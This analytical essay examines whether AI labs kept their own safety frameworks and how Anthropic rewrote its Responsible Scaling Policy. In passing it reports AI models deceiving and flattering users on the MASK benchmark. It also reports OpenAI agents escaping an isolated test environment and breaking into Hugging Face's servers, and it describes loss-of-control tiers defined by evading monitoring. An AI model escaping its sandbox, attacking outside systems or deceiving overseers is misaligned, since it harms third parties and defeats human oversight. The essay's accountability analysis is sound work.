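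xAI had a better defence that it did not use. Near the end of the framework, it wrote that for some types of release the expected benefits might "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example was giving a model with hacking skills to trusted defenders. The watchdogs' short descriptions of the rule leave this passage out. But xAI's model card contains no such weighing of benefits against risks, and if the passage could excuse any release, the limit would mean nothing. This is a clear breach, and the clearest of the cases here. It had no legal consequences under California's SB 53, which took effect four months later.

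The breach is better evidence of how seriously xAI took its own rule than of how dangerous the model was. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. On that view, xAI failed to meet a very lax limit it had set for itself on a nearly irrelevant test.

xAI had a second limit, which is harder to check. Its models were to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. The card for Grok Code Fast 1 has no result for that test. It does report that the model answered none of the harmful requests in a more general set, which covers crimes from fraud to hacking. The two are easy to confuse. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the reasoning version of a later model answered 7 per cent of the general requests, which looks like a breach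 of the one-in-twenty limit until one notices that the limit applies to different questions.

That later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent on MASK in November 2025. Gallagher mistakenly calls this an honesty rate. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, it is the rate of deception, up from 43 per cent for Grok 4. The score was one percentage point under the limit. If xAI used about 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move the score by 1.6 points either way, so a result this close cannot reliably show whether the model met the limit.

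A score just under the limit might mean that xAI kept working on the model until it passed, or it might be luck, since Grok 4 was already under the limit and the new model had moved closer to it. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, rose much more sharply, from 7 per cent in Grok 4 to 19 per cent in the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and 23 per cent in the non-reasoning version. xAI's framework listed sycophancy as a trait to measure but set no limit for it, so the increase broke no rule.

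### Google's duty to reassess Deep Think

Version 3.0 of Google's framework, from September 2025, commits the company to assessing the risks of every new frontier model before or at its first release to outsiders. Google must assess later versions of the same model again if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It runs benchmarks to judge whether an increase is material, but does not say how large the increase has to be. The steps of an assessment need not be repeated where an earlier assessment "is still appropriate".

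On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer before answering. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project could not find a new risk evaluation and asked Google whether it had published one.

Gallagher reports that a Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google said that it had run "additional safety evaluations" and that these had shown the model to be safe enough to release. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and that the public had used an unannounced model for seven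 days while Google cited the evaluations of its predecessor.

Google's obligations under the framework depended on whether Deep Think was a new model or an update to Gemini 3 Pro. A new model required an assessment regardless of its scores. If Deep Think was an update, Google had to reassess it only if the gain was material, and could argue that its earlier work was still appropriate. The timing makes Gallagher's explanation plausible, but Google denied it, and nobody outside the company has shown which model was running.

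Even on Google's account, a score 2.7 times as high is hard to call immaterial. But one reasoning benchmark does not measure the ability to build a weapon, and a model can get much better at abstract puzzles without coming near any of Google's danger levels. Google also tries to set the alert thresholds for its tests low enough that a model will trigger them before it becomes dangerous, with a margin for improvements made before the next assessment.

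The passage on reassessment requires Google to carry out an assessment but not to publish the result. Google may have kept its promise in private if the "additional safety evaluations" amounted to the full assessment its framework describes, but they may also have been a few quick checks. Google could settle the matter by publishing what it tested and when. Until then, the missing disclosure does not show a breach. SB 53, however, requires a published risk summary for each new model, so which model was running in those seven days could also matter legally.

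### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety framework. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI did so without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The rating called for safeguards against misuse, which stop a customer from using the model to attack somebody, and safeguards against misalignment, which stop the model itself from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI clearly put the safeguards against misuse in place. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and set up automatic monitors that pass suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2,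 a model with weaker hacking skills.

The Midas Project alleged that the misalignment safeguards were missing and that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, which requires these safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to pursue a goal for a long period without supervision. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but pointed out that it had explained its reading in the system card.

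That explanation came late in the system card. Gallagher notes that OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating. On page 29, OpenAI acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the framework's wording was unambiguous.

Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it would have to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy, and Gallagher reports that OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for this. OpenAI assumed that the model had reached the High level for hacking without being able to prove it, yet proceeded as if the model lacked long-range autonomy, without being able to establish that either. Had it been equally cautious about both, its own reading would have required the misalignment safeguards.

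This argument makes OpenAI's position look weak, but it doesn't prove a breach, because a company can follow a badly designed rule. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation on the day of the release, which would help it against a charge of misleading the public. The disclosure would help less against a charge of not following the framework, because a developer that could resolve every ambiguity in its own favour on launch day could hardly break its own rules. Whether OpenAI complied depends on how to read one clause, and nobody independent is responsible for deciding that before a model is released.

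### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how its practices meet the law in California and the EU. OpenAI calls it "our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of SB 53. The older Preparedness Framework remains in use, and OpenAI calls it the foundation of its approach. SB 53 fines a company for breaking the framework it adopted under the law, so OpenAI can now probably argue that breaching the Preparedness Framework alone does not violate the law. Anthropic's separate compliance document has much the same legal effect.

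The new framework covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For most of them, OpenAI describes three tiers of rising capability. For loss of control, a tier 2 model can do long, complex tasks about as well as an expert and can reliably evade several methods of monitoring. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and people watching it and its written reasoning could not rule out that it was evading their control.

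The Midas Project alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had not used these tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September did not mention the tiers and had no sections matching the four risks. The Midas Project counts at least three violations in 2026. Three fines at the legal maximum would total $3 million.

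OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It added that it publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks, that the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements.

Forlini describes the rule as a promise to assign each new model a tier in each of the four categories, with set safeguards for each tier. What OpenAI wrote is looser:

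- It estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable".
- It gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it calls an exploratory area, and warns that most of the loss-of-control tiers may change substantially.
- It lists safeguards in general terms and doesn't tie particular ones to particular tiers.
- It promises to publish "details" of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches, without promising to name the tier.

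OpenAI could therefore leave out the tier numbers without clearly breaking its commitment. Readers can still roughly work out the tier for two of the four risks. Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons has essentially the same definition as "High" in the Preparedness Framework. Tier 3 for cyber offence resembles the framework's "Critical" level for hacking, since both describe a model that can carry out advanced attacks by itself.

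Loss of control is different because, as The Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it, so a system card based on that framework leaves readers with little to translate. OpenAI was also less guarded here than elsewhere in the new document, writing that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, as it does for cyberattacks and weapons. Either OpenAI did not make these estimates for Astra, or it made them and left them out of the system card.

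Park reports in *OpenAI’s Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* that Astra's internal reasoning is much harder to read than its predecessor's. This matters because the loss-of-control tiers depend partly on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning.

OpenAI also writes that it records the results of its assessments in a report on each model, and it treats these reports as the "transparency reports" that SB 53 requires. If a report on Astra contains the loss-of-control assessment and OpenAI published it somewhere other than the system card, the company has a good defence. If no such report is public, its position is much weaker, because SB 53 requires a published summary regardless of the qualifying phrases in the framework. The charge is therefore serious more because of the missing loss-of-control assessment than because of the missing tier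 numbers.

### California goes to court over something else

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, two months after the Midas Project's allegations, over a different event. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. It says OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

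The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. This choice may have practical advantages. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Those profits could far exceed a fine of $1 million per violation under SB 53. SB 53 may still matter in the case, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws.

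OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found. Pusateri said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state disputes this, saying that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has yet tested either account.

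In the security section of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published less than two months before the episode, OpenAI wrote that it runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning limits on outgoing connections, and that its environments "are continuously monitored". OpenAI disclosed that the agents got out. That alone does not show that it broke this commitment, since restrictions can be in place and still fail. The promise of continuous monitoring is harder to reconcile with the state's claim that OpenAI heard about the attack from the victim. If the claim is true, this may be a stronger example of a compliance gap than anything in the dispute over tiers.

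### Rules that seem to have held

The GPT-5.3-Codex release also provides some of the better evidence that a framework can change what a company does. At launch, OpenAI did not fully open the model to software developers through its API, which lets customers build a model into their own programs and run it at scale. It held back this access even though programmers are the customers most likely to want it for what OpenAI called its most capable coding model. OpenAI also limited sensitive security work to vetted professionals, as Fortune (2026) reported that day. It passed some programmers' requests to an older model. OpenAI attributes the extra safeguards to the High rating.

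In a single release, OpenAI seems to have accepted commercial costs to meet one part of its framework while disputing that another part applied. A verdict of "complied" or "violated" would not capture both.

In its system card of 3 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. It was the first time the company had given a model that rating. According to the personal blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), OpenAI had announced two days earlier that it would withhold the model's most advanced abilities from the public, and then released the model without them. OpenAI's guide to Trusted Access, its programme for approved security users, is consistent with this account because it includes developer instructions for a separate GPT-6 Cyber.

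It is hard to tell how much of this restraint was due to the framework. The blog post also reports that Anthropic reserved its Mythos 5.1 model for selected organisations on the same day as OpenAI's announcement. The two rivals have different frameworks but made similar decisions, which suggests that they had other reasons as well. A company that sold a powerful hacking tool to anyone who wanted it would face lawsuits, angry governments and perhaps attacks on its own systems. The framework may have determined only what OpenAI restricted and when.

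The case that the framework led to the limits is somewhat stronger for Codex. OpenAI had no proof that the model was dangerous enough for the High rating, so fear of an immediate scandal is a less convincing explanation. Anthropic made a similar decision when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Both companies accepted drawbacks when they could no longer rule out a danger.

### How far the cases can be generalised

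The disputes differ in how much more evidence it would take to resolve them.

| Release | Verdict | What could change or settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Clear breach | Records showing that xAI weighed the benefits against the MASK result before release |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | Narrowly within the limit | A repeat of the test with more questions |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Missing disclosure | The date and content of Google's extra evaluations, and the identity of the underlying model |
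| GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed wording | A ruling on the clause by a court or an agreed outside reviewer |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Missing disclosure, and disputed wording on the tiers | A published assessment of loss of control for each model |

The Midas Project's method is good at finding such cases. The group quotes the company's text, gives dates and reports the replies it receives, so readers can check the charge. Checking is worthwhile, because Gallagher reverses the Grok 4.1 figure and leaves out both xAI's allowance for benefits and Google's allowance for earlier assessments that still apply. Gallagher also writes that xAI justified its coding model by claiming the threshold didn't apply, when xAI had not mentioned the threshold. None of these errors overturns a charge, but all except the Grok 4.1 error make the company's position look simpler or worse than it was. The Grok 4.1 error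 is mainly confusing, since Gallagher still puts the model "just below the threshold".

A watchdog's list of violations cannot show how often companies comply. Suppose four companies each release ten models a year, each release falls under twenty promises, and the watchdog finds four breaches. Measured against all 800 chances to break a promise, the breach rate is 0.5 per cent. But if outsiders can check only one promise in twenty, they could have found a breach in only 40 of those cases, and the rate among those is 10 per cent. The real figures needed for either calculation don't exist.

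The cases are also an unrepresentative sample of the breaches that occur. Outsiders could catch xAI because it had set a numerical limit, run the test and published a result that broke the limit. A company that skipped the test, or ran it and didn't publish the result, would have been safer from criticism. Breaches during training or internal use are even harder for outsiders to detect. The Hugging Face attack became public only after the agents had broken into someone else's computers.

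Researchers could make a fairer estimate by listing every checkable commitment before the year's releases, drawing a random sample and recording whether the company kept each one, including those that nobody complains about. The sample would have to be fairly large. If they checked 40 commitments and found no breach, the true breach rate could still plausibly be as high as 7 per cent. They would also need access to test records that companies now keep private, or the sample would again be limited to what the companies chose to publish.

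## How companies have rewritten their own commitments

A company that expects to fall short of its own rules may prefer to change them first, so that it doesn't break any rule in force. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case study because the company keeps old versions online and explains most of its changes. Over nine versions, Anthropic has dropped most of its promises to stop while promising to disclose more.

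### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with its central pledge "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which the company later dropped. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of Anthropic's revisions.

| | 1.0 (September 2023) | 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | 3.0 (February 2026) | 3.4 (July 2026) |
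|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause commitment | Pauses training or delays release whenever safeguards lag behind the models | Doesn't train or release models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Delays only if it clearly leads, or if all rivals at the same level have strong safeguards | As in 3.0, but would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases |
| Competitor clause | May relax its safeguards in an "extreme emergency" | May relax them if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Owes stronger safeguards only in the two cases above | As in 3.0 |
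| Security for future models | ASL-3, and a promise to define what comes next before models get there | ASL-3, then ASL-4 | ASL-3, with RAND's fourth level only a recommendation to the industry | As in 3.0 |
| AI research threshold | None | Automating an entry-level researcher's job, and dramatically speeding up AI progress (separate levels from 2.1) | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Replacing all its researchers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
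| Roadmap and Risk Reports | Neither | Neither, but reports on capabilities and safeguards | Both | Both, with public notice of every redaction |

Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in stages. GovAI notes that in 2023, Anthropic's example of an "extreme emergency" was a reckless bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. From 2024, the clause required only that a rival be about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and press the US government to act.

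In version 3.0, Anthropic changed what it must do by default when it doesn't know how well its rivals protect their models. Under version 2, if it built a model that crossed the AI research threshold, it owed the stronger safeguards unless it could point to a rival that lacked them. Under version 3.4, it has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every rival that will have one can show the risk is contained. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell, and in those cases the policy now lets it go ahead. A single rival without adequate safeguards is also enough to release Anthropic from the duty to match rivals that have them.

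Anthropic had already loosened smaller promises. When it replaced version 1.0 of its policy in October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the old rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the text, skipped some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design the tests in one area to show the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic changed or clarified the rules on three of these points and said it would track the gaps in technique. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards, and made it a reason for more testing instead.

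Some changes made commitments stricter. Anthropic added thresholds for AI research in 2024 and for help to state weapons programmes in 2025. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing what rivals are doing, the Trust and the board must both approve the report. In July, however, Anthropic stopped guaranteeing that all staff with regular clearance could read the unredacted reports, and now guarantees this only for at least 200 employees.

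The Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of safety goals. The company says these are not hard commitments, but that it will report whether it meets them and avoid lowering a goal just because it can't reach it. In April 2026 it reported meeting two goals, launching some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Both were fairly easy. A harder goal was to build an internal method that finds at least as many ways around its weapons classifiers as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty do. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of doing this by January 2027, but *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that, by the company's own assessment, it met the goal in October 2026.

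### Karnofsky's case for letting go of the pause

In February 2025, Holden Karnofsky began pushing for a rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the new version took effect a year later. He argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy had started to do harm, for reasons largely unrelated to any single model.

Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would reach the upper thresholds for weapons and AI research within two years. Staff generally understood these thresholds to require security against state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years. Anyone who judged that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have done the company great harm for what Karnofsky considered little public benefit, which is why he felt pressure to declare that models fell short.

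Karnofsky describes a wide "grey zone" between the point where a company can no longer make a good case that a model is safe and the point where anyone can make a convincing case that it is dangerous. The first policies were written as if there were a single threshold, which a company would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough for governments to take notice. Anthropic entered the grey zone with its ASL-3 decision in May 2025 and was still in it nine months later. Karnofsky thinks that if one company alone stopped there, it would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

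Karnofsky also worries that a rigid promise can bind a company to the wrong action, so that staff end up meeting the letter of a requirement they no longer find sensible and colleagues come to resent safety work in general. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has written a private document about them, but he doubts anyone could define them well enough in advance to base a promise on them.

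Karnofsky considered having Anthropic keep the old text and use its competitor clause when needed, but decided against it. He expected that using the clause would alarm nobody, and that other developers would learn they could drop such commitments as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. He also thought staff could not work towards the old safeguards and an achievable Roadmap at once.

The argument about distorted judgement is persuasive, but it supports other remedies besides Karnofsky's. If a company can't be trusted to assess itself when a bad result would have serious consequences for it, it can reduce those consequences or have someone else do the assessment. Anthropic did a lot to reduce the consequences but only a little to bring in outside assessors. It required outside review of risk reports only for models above the AI research threshold, and only if it had heavily redacted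 the public version.

### Did the old policy change anything?

Karnofsky's best evidence that the old policy affected Anthropic's conduct is the ASL-3 safeguards, especially the defences against jailbreaks. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 support part of his account. The company planned to build classifiers and user vetting, with slower monitoring afterwards and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards seven months later.

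The sequence shows that staff were building what the policy called for, but the claim that they would not have built it anyway depends on the word of Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic. His account includes a detail that would be odd to invent. He says that after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, people who wanted to change a classifier or grant an exemption were often reminded that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. The duty to publish put pressure on staff without any threat of a pause, and he hopes the Risk Reports will do roughly the same.

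Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubts that the jailbreak work was much of a success. In a reply to Karnofsky's post, he estimated that anyone can break any model's defences with about ten hours of work, a minor obstacle for someone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. He added that he had spent perhaps five hours thinking about the question. Even if he is right, Karnofsky's narrower claim can still be true, because a policy can make a company work hard on a safeguard that turns out to be weak.

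### Broken promises

Critics mostly accept that the old promise was a bad one, but they object that Anthropic benefited from it for over two years. Mowshowitz (2026) collects the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, once rebuked a critic who said the policy left unclear when the company would pause, and quoted its commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it could not back out later. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and supports the new version, conceded that staff had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement.

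Anthropic's policy always allowed revision, so the company did not break it by changing it. But people who took jobs at Anthropic or defended it in public relied on what its staff told them as well as on the text. Mowshowitz compares this with an earlier belief, which he shared, that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The company never quite promised that either, and in his view it did nothing to correct the impression.

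Mowshowitz and Karnofsky disagree most about what a commitment is for. Karnofsky wishes people would judge each revision on its merits and not treat loosening a promise as dishonourable in itself. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the enforcement mechanism. No court enforces a voluntary promise, so if nobody objects when a company withdraws it, the promise only ever described what the company felt like doing. On this view, the anger Karnofsky regrets is what made the old policy work, and Karnofsky himself says it worked because missing a public target would be embarrassing.

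Mowshowitz still prefers an open retreat to a silent one. So does GovAI, which disliked the update at first but warmed to it on closer reading. It thinks Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the competitor clause, or dropped it and explained why, and that the last option was best. GovAI never thought a pause was likely, and it values the Risk Reports because they cover models that only the company's own staff use. But it expects that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A report of high risk won't cause the alarm that a pause would have.

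GovAI also thinks Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level. Neither promise would have put the company far behind its rivals, so competition can't explain why they are missing.

Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, raised a different concern. He said that a sharp threshold at least gives everyone a moment to stop and look, and that without one, danger may rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

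### Whether other companies followed

GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse for their own, but most of what it feared had already happened. In February 2025 Google wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which made its duties depend on what rivals had released. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. OpenAI must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than that developer.

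All three companies therefore had a way out of their commitments at least ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0. If they copied it from Anthropic, they used the 2024 version or an earlier one. OpenAI's conditions are in some ways stricter than Anthropic's current ones. OpenAI has to confirm what a rival did before it can relax its commitments, while Anthropic takes on extra obligations only if it has evidence about its rivals.

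It is harder to tell whether later revisions followed Anthropic's example. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that all four companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone, but this doesn't show which company led the change. Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, two months after Anthropic, so it had time to react. However, Meta's new framework is more detailed than its old one, so the company did not simply use the revision to promise less. Competition and the new laws put pressure on all four companies at the same time, and would probably have led to many of these changes without Anthropic's example.

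Karnofsky hoped companies would imitate each other in a better way, by competing on the quality of their published risk assessments rather than the wording of their policies. He admits that nothing in the policy's text requires these assessments to be good.

### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company explains that it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it considers most important. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, whereas SB 53 defines the term with specific thresholds.

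The objection to this arrangement is that the law doesn't cover Anthropic's most detailed promises. The voluntary policy contains the Roadmap's goals, the timetable for risk reports, the competitor commitments and the board's duty to approve a decision that relies on rivals' conduct. Anthropic could break all of these without breaching the framework that California enforces, unless it repeated them in the compliance document. It can also revise them more easily, because SB 53 requires it to justify changes to the compliance document, while only its own rules require it to record changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

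The charge is accurate, but the practical loss is probably modest. The fines are trivial for Anthropic, and applying them to the Roadmap would give the company's lawyers a reason to cut goals from it. The public does lose an official with the power to demand documents. Ordinary law may partly make up for that. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and a listed company risks lawsuits if it misleads investors about its safety policy, whichever document contains the promise.

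### Reaching the AI research threshold

Nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic announced that it had reached the kind of threshold the commitment was meant for. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met the AI research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, because the filing covers the company's whole research effort rather than a single model.

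Anthropic counts the threshold as met if AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate, or Anthropic expects them to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, two years' progress in one means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed this definition to exclude cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown. If easy discoveries were running out and progress without AI tools would fall to half its usual rate, tools that restored the usual rate would have doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. It reasons that such a trend is likely to continue steadily, whereas the threshold is meant to identify progress that feeds on itself. Four months later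 the company declared the threshold met anyway.

Karnofsky reads version 2.2 as requiring a pause or slowdown if the equivalent threshold was crossed. Anthropic might have objected that the old rule concerned what a model could do, not what the company expected. Version 3.4 instead gives Anthropic a list of tasks, including security research, complete logs of its internal AI development, and systematic tests of how its models behave. It requires a delay only in the two competitor scenarios.

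The announcement supports Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to be honest once honesty had less serious consequences. Anthropic seems unlikely to have volunteered the same finding nine days before its stock market debut if the finding had obliged it to stop training. But the disclosure may still have come late, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

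### Six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic made the decision because it wanted to require a higher standard for the next generation, not because of an incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects.

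After withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily held back a training run, which nothing in version 3.4 clearly required. It had promised to delay if it had a clear lead, but Amodei describes American developers as rarely more than a few months apart. Karnofsky could fairly say that flexibility left room for the right decision. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic chose when to hold back, for how long and by what standard, and that a real commitment would not have left those choices to the company.

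The six-week delay seems to do little to slow AI down. Using the AI progress model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because research continues in the meantime. When the run starts in January, it will presumably benefit from whatever Anthropic's researchers have learned since November.

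Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that this would matter more than the pretraining delay. By his estimate, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the coming acceleration, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They use the AI Futures Project's model, as Lifland does, so the two estimates are not independent.

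Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly small. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85. His criticism is reasonable if the purpose is to slow the whole field, but the stated purpose of the pretraining delay was to secure and align one model. Six weeks of work might help with that even if the overall timeline barely changes, and the forecast does not measure any such benefit.

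The cost to Anthropic is also unclear. If the next model comes out six weeks late and 5 per cent of revenue depends on it, the company would lose about $470 million at its October sales rate. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the share price rose on the news, so investors were evidently not frightened. Mowshowitz had promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Six weeks without pretraining, while other research continues, probably does not meet that condition.

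In the same essay, Amodei called for the old rule to return as a law. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he wants governments to be able to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This fits the argument in version 3.0 that such a rule makes sense only if it binds everyone. It also partly answers GovAI's complaint in the spring that Anthropic was not pushing for regulation as hard as its own reasoning implied it should. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. On 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, so the waiting period is promised in an essay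 but is not part of the policy.

### Telling a correction from an evasion

Revising a rule is a correction if the rule was failing at its purpose, and an evasion if the rule was working but the company did not want the burden of following it. Companies give respectable reasons in both cases, so outsiders have to judge by other evidence, starting with the date of the revision.

The change that looks most like an evasion is one Anthropic made in a footnote in May 2025, the month it switched on ASL-3. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand, having previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Its official reason was that the main danger came from many people getting hold of an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to that than theft by one of the few employees able to manage it. Karnofsky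 later wrote that protection against skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. The argument about risk may be correct, but Anthropic lowered the requirement to something it could meet just as the requirement fell due, and didn't say in its log that it couldn't meet the old one.

Version 3.0 is a more mixed case. Anthropic did not hide a breach, but it removed a promise shortly before keeping it would have become burdensome. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower AI research threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later Anthropic abolished the threshold. The timing looks very bad, but Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage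 by that model, which covered much of the same ground, and Thomas says that drafts of the new policy had circulated among staff for at least three months. Anthropic also announced openly what it was giving up.

The longer interval between tests looks like a genuine correction. Anthropic admitted the lapse, which was tiny, and the reason it gave is testable. If three months was too short for good work, later tests should include the techniques Anthropic admitted skipping in 2024. Outsiders can look for them in the system cards.

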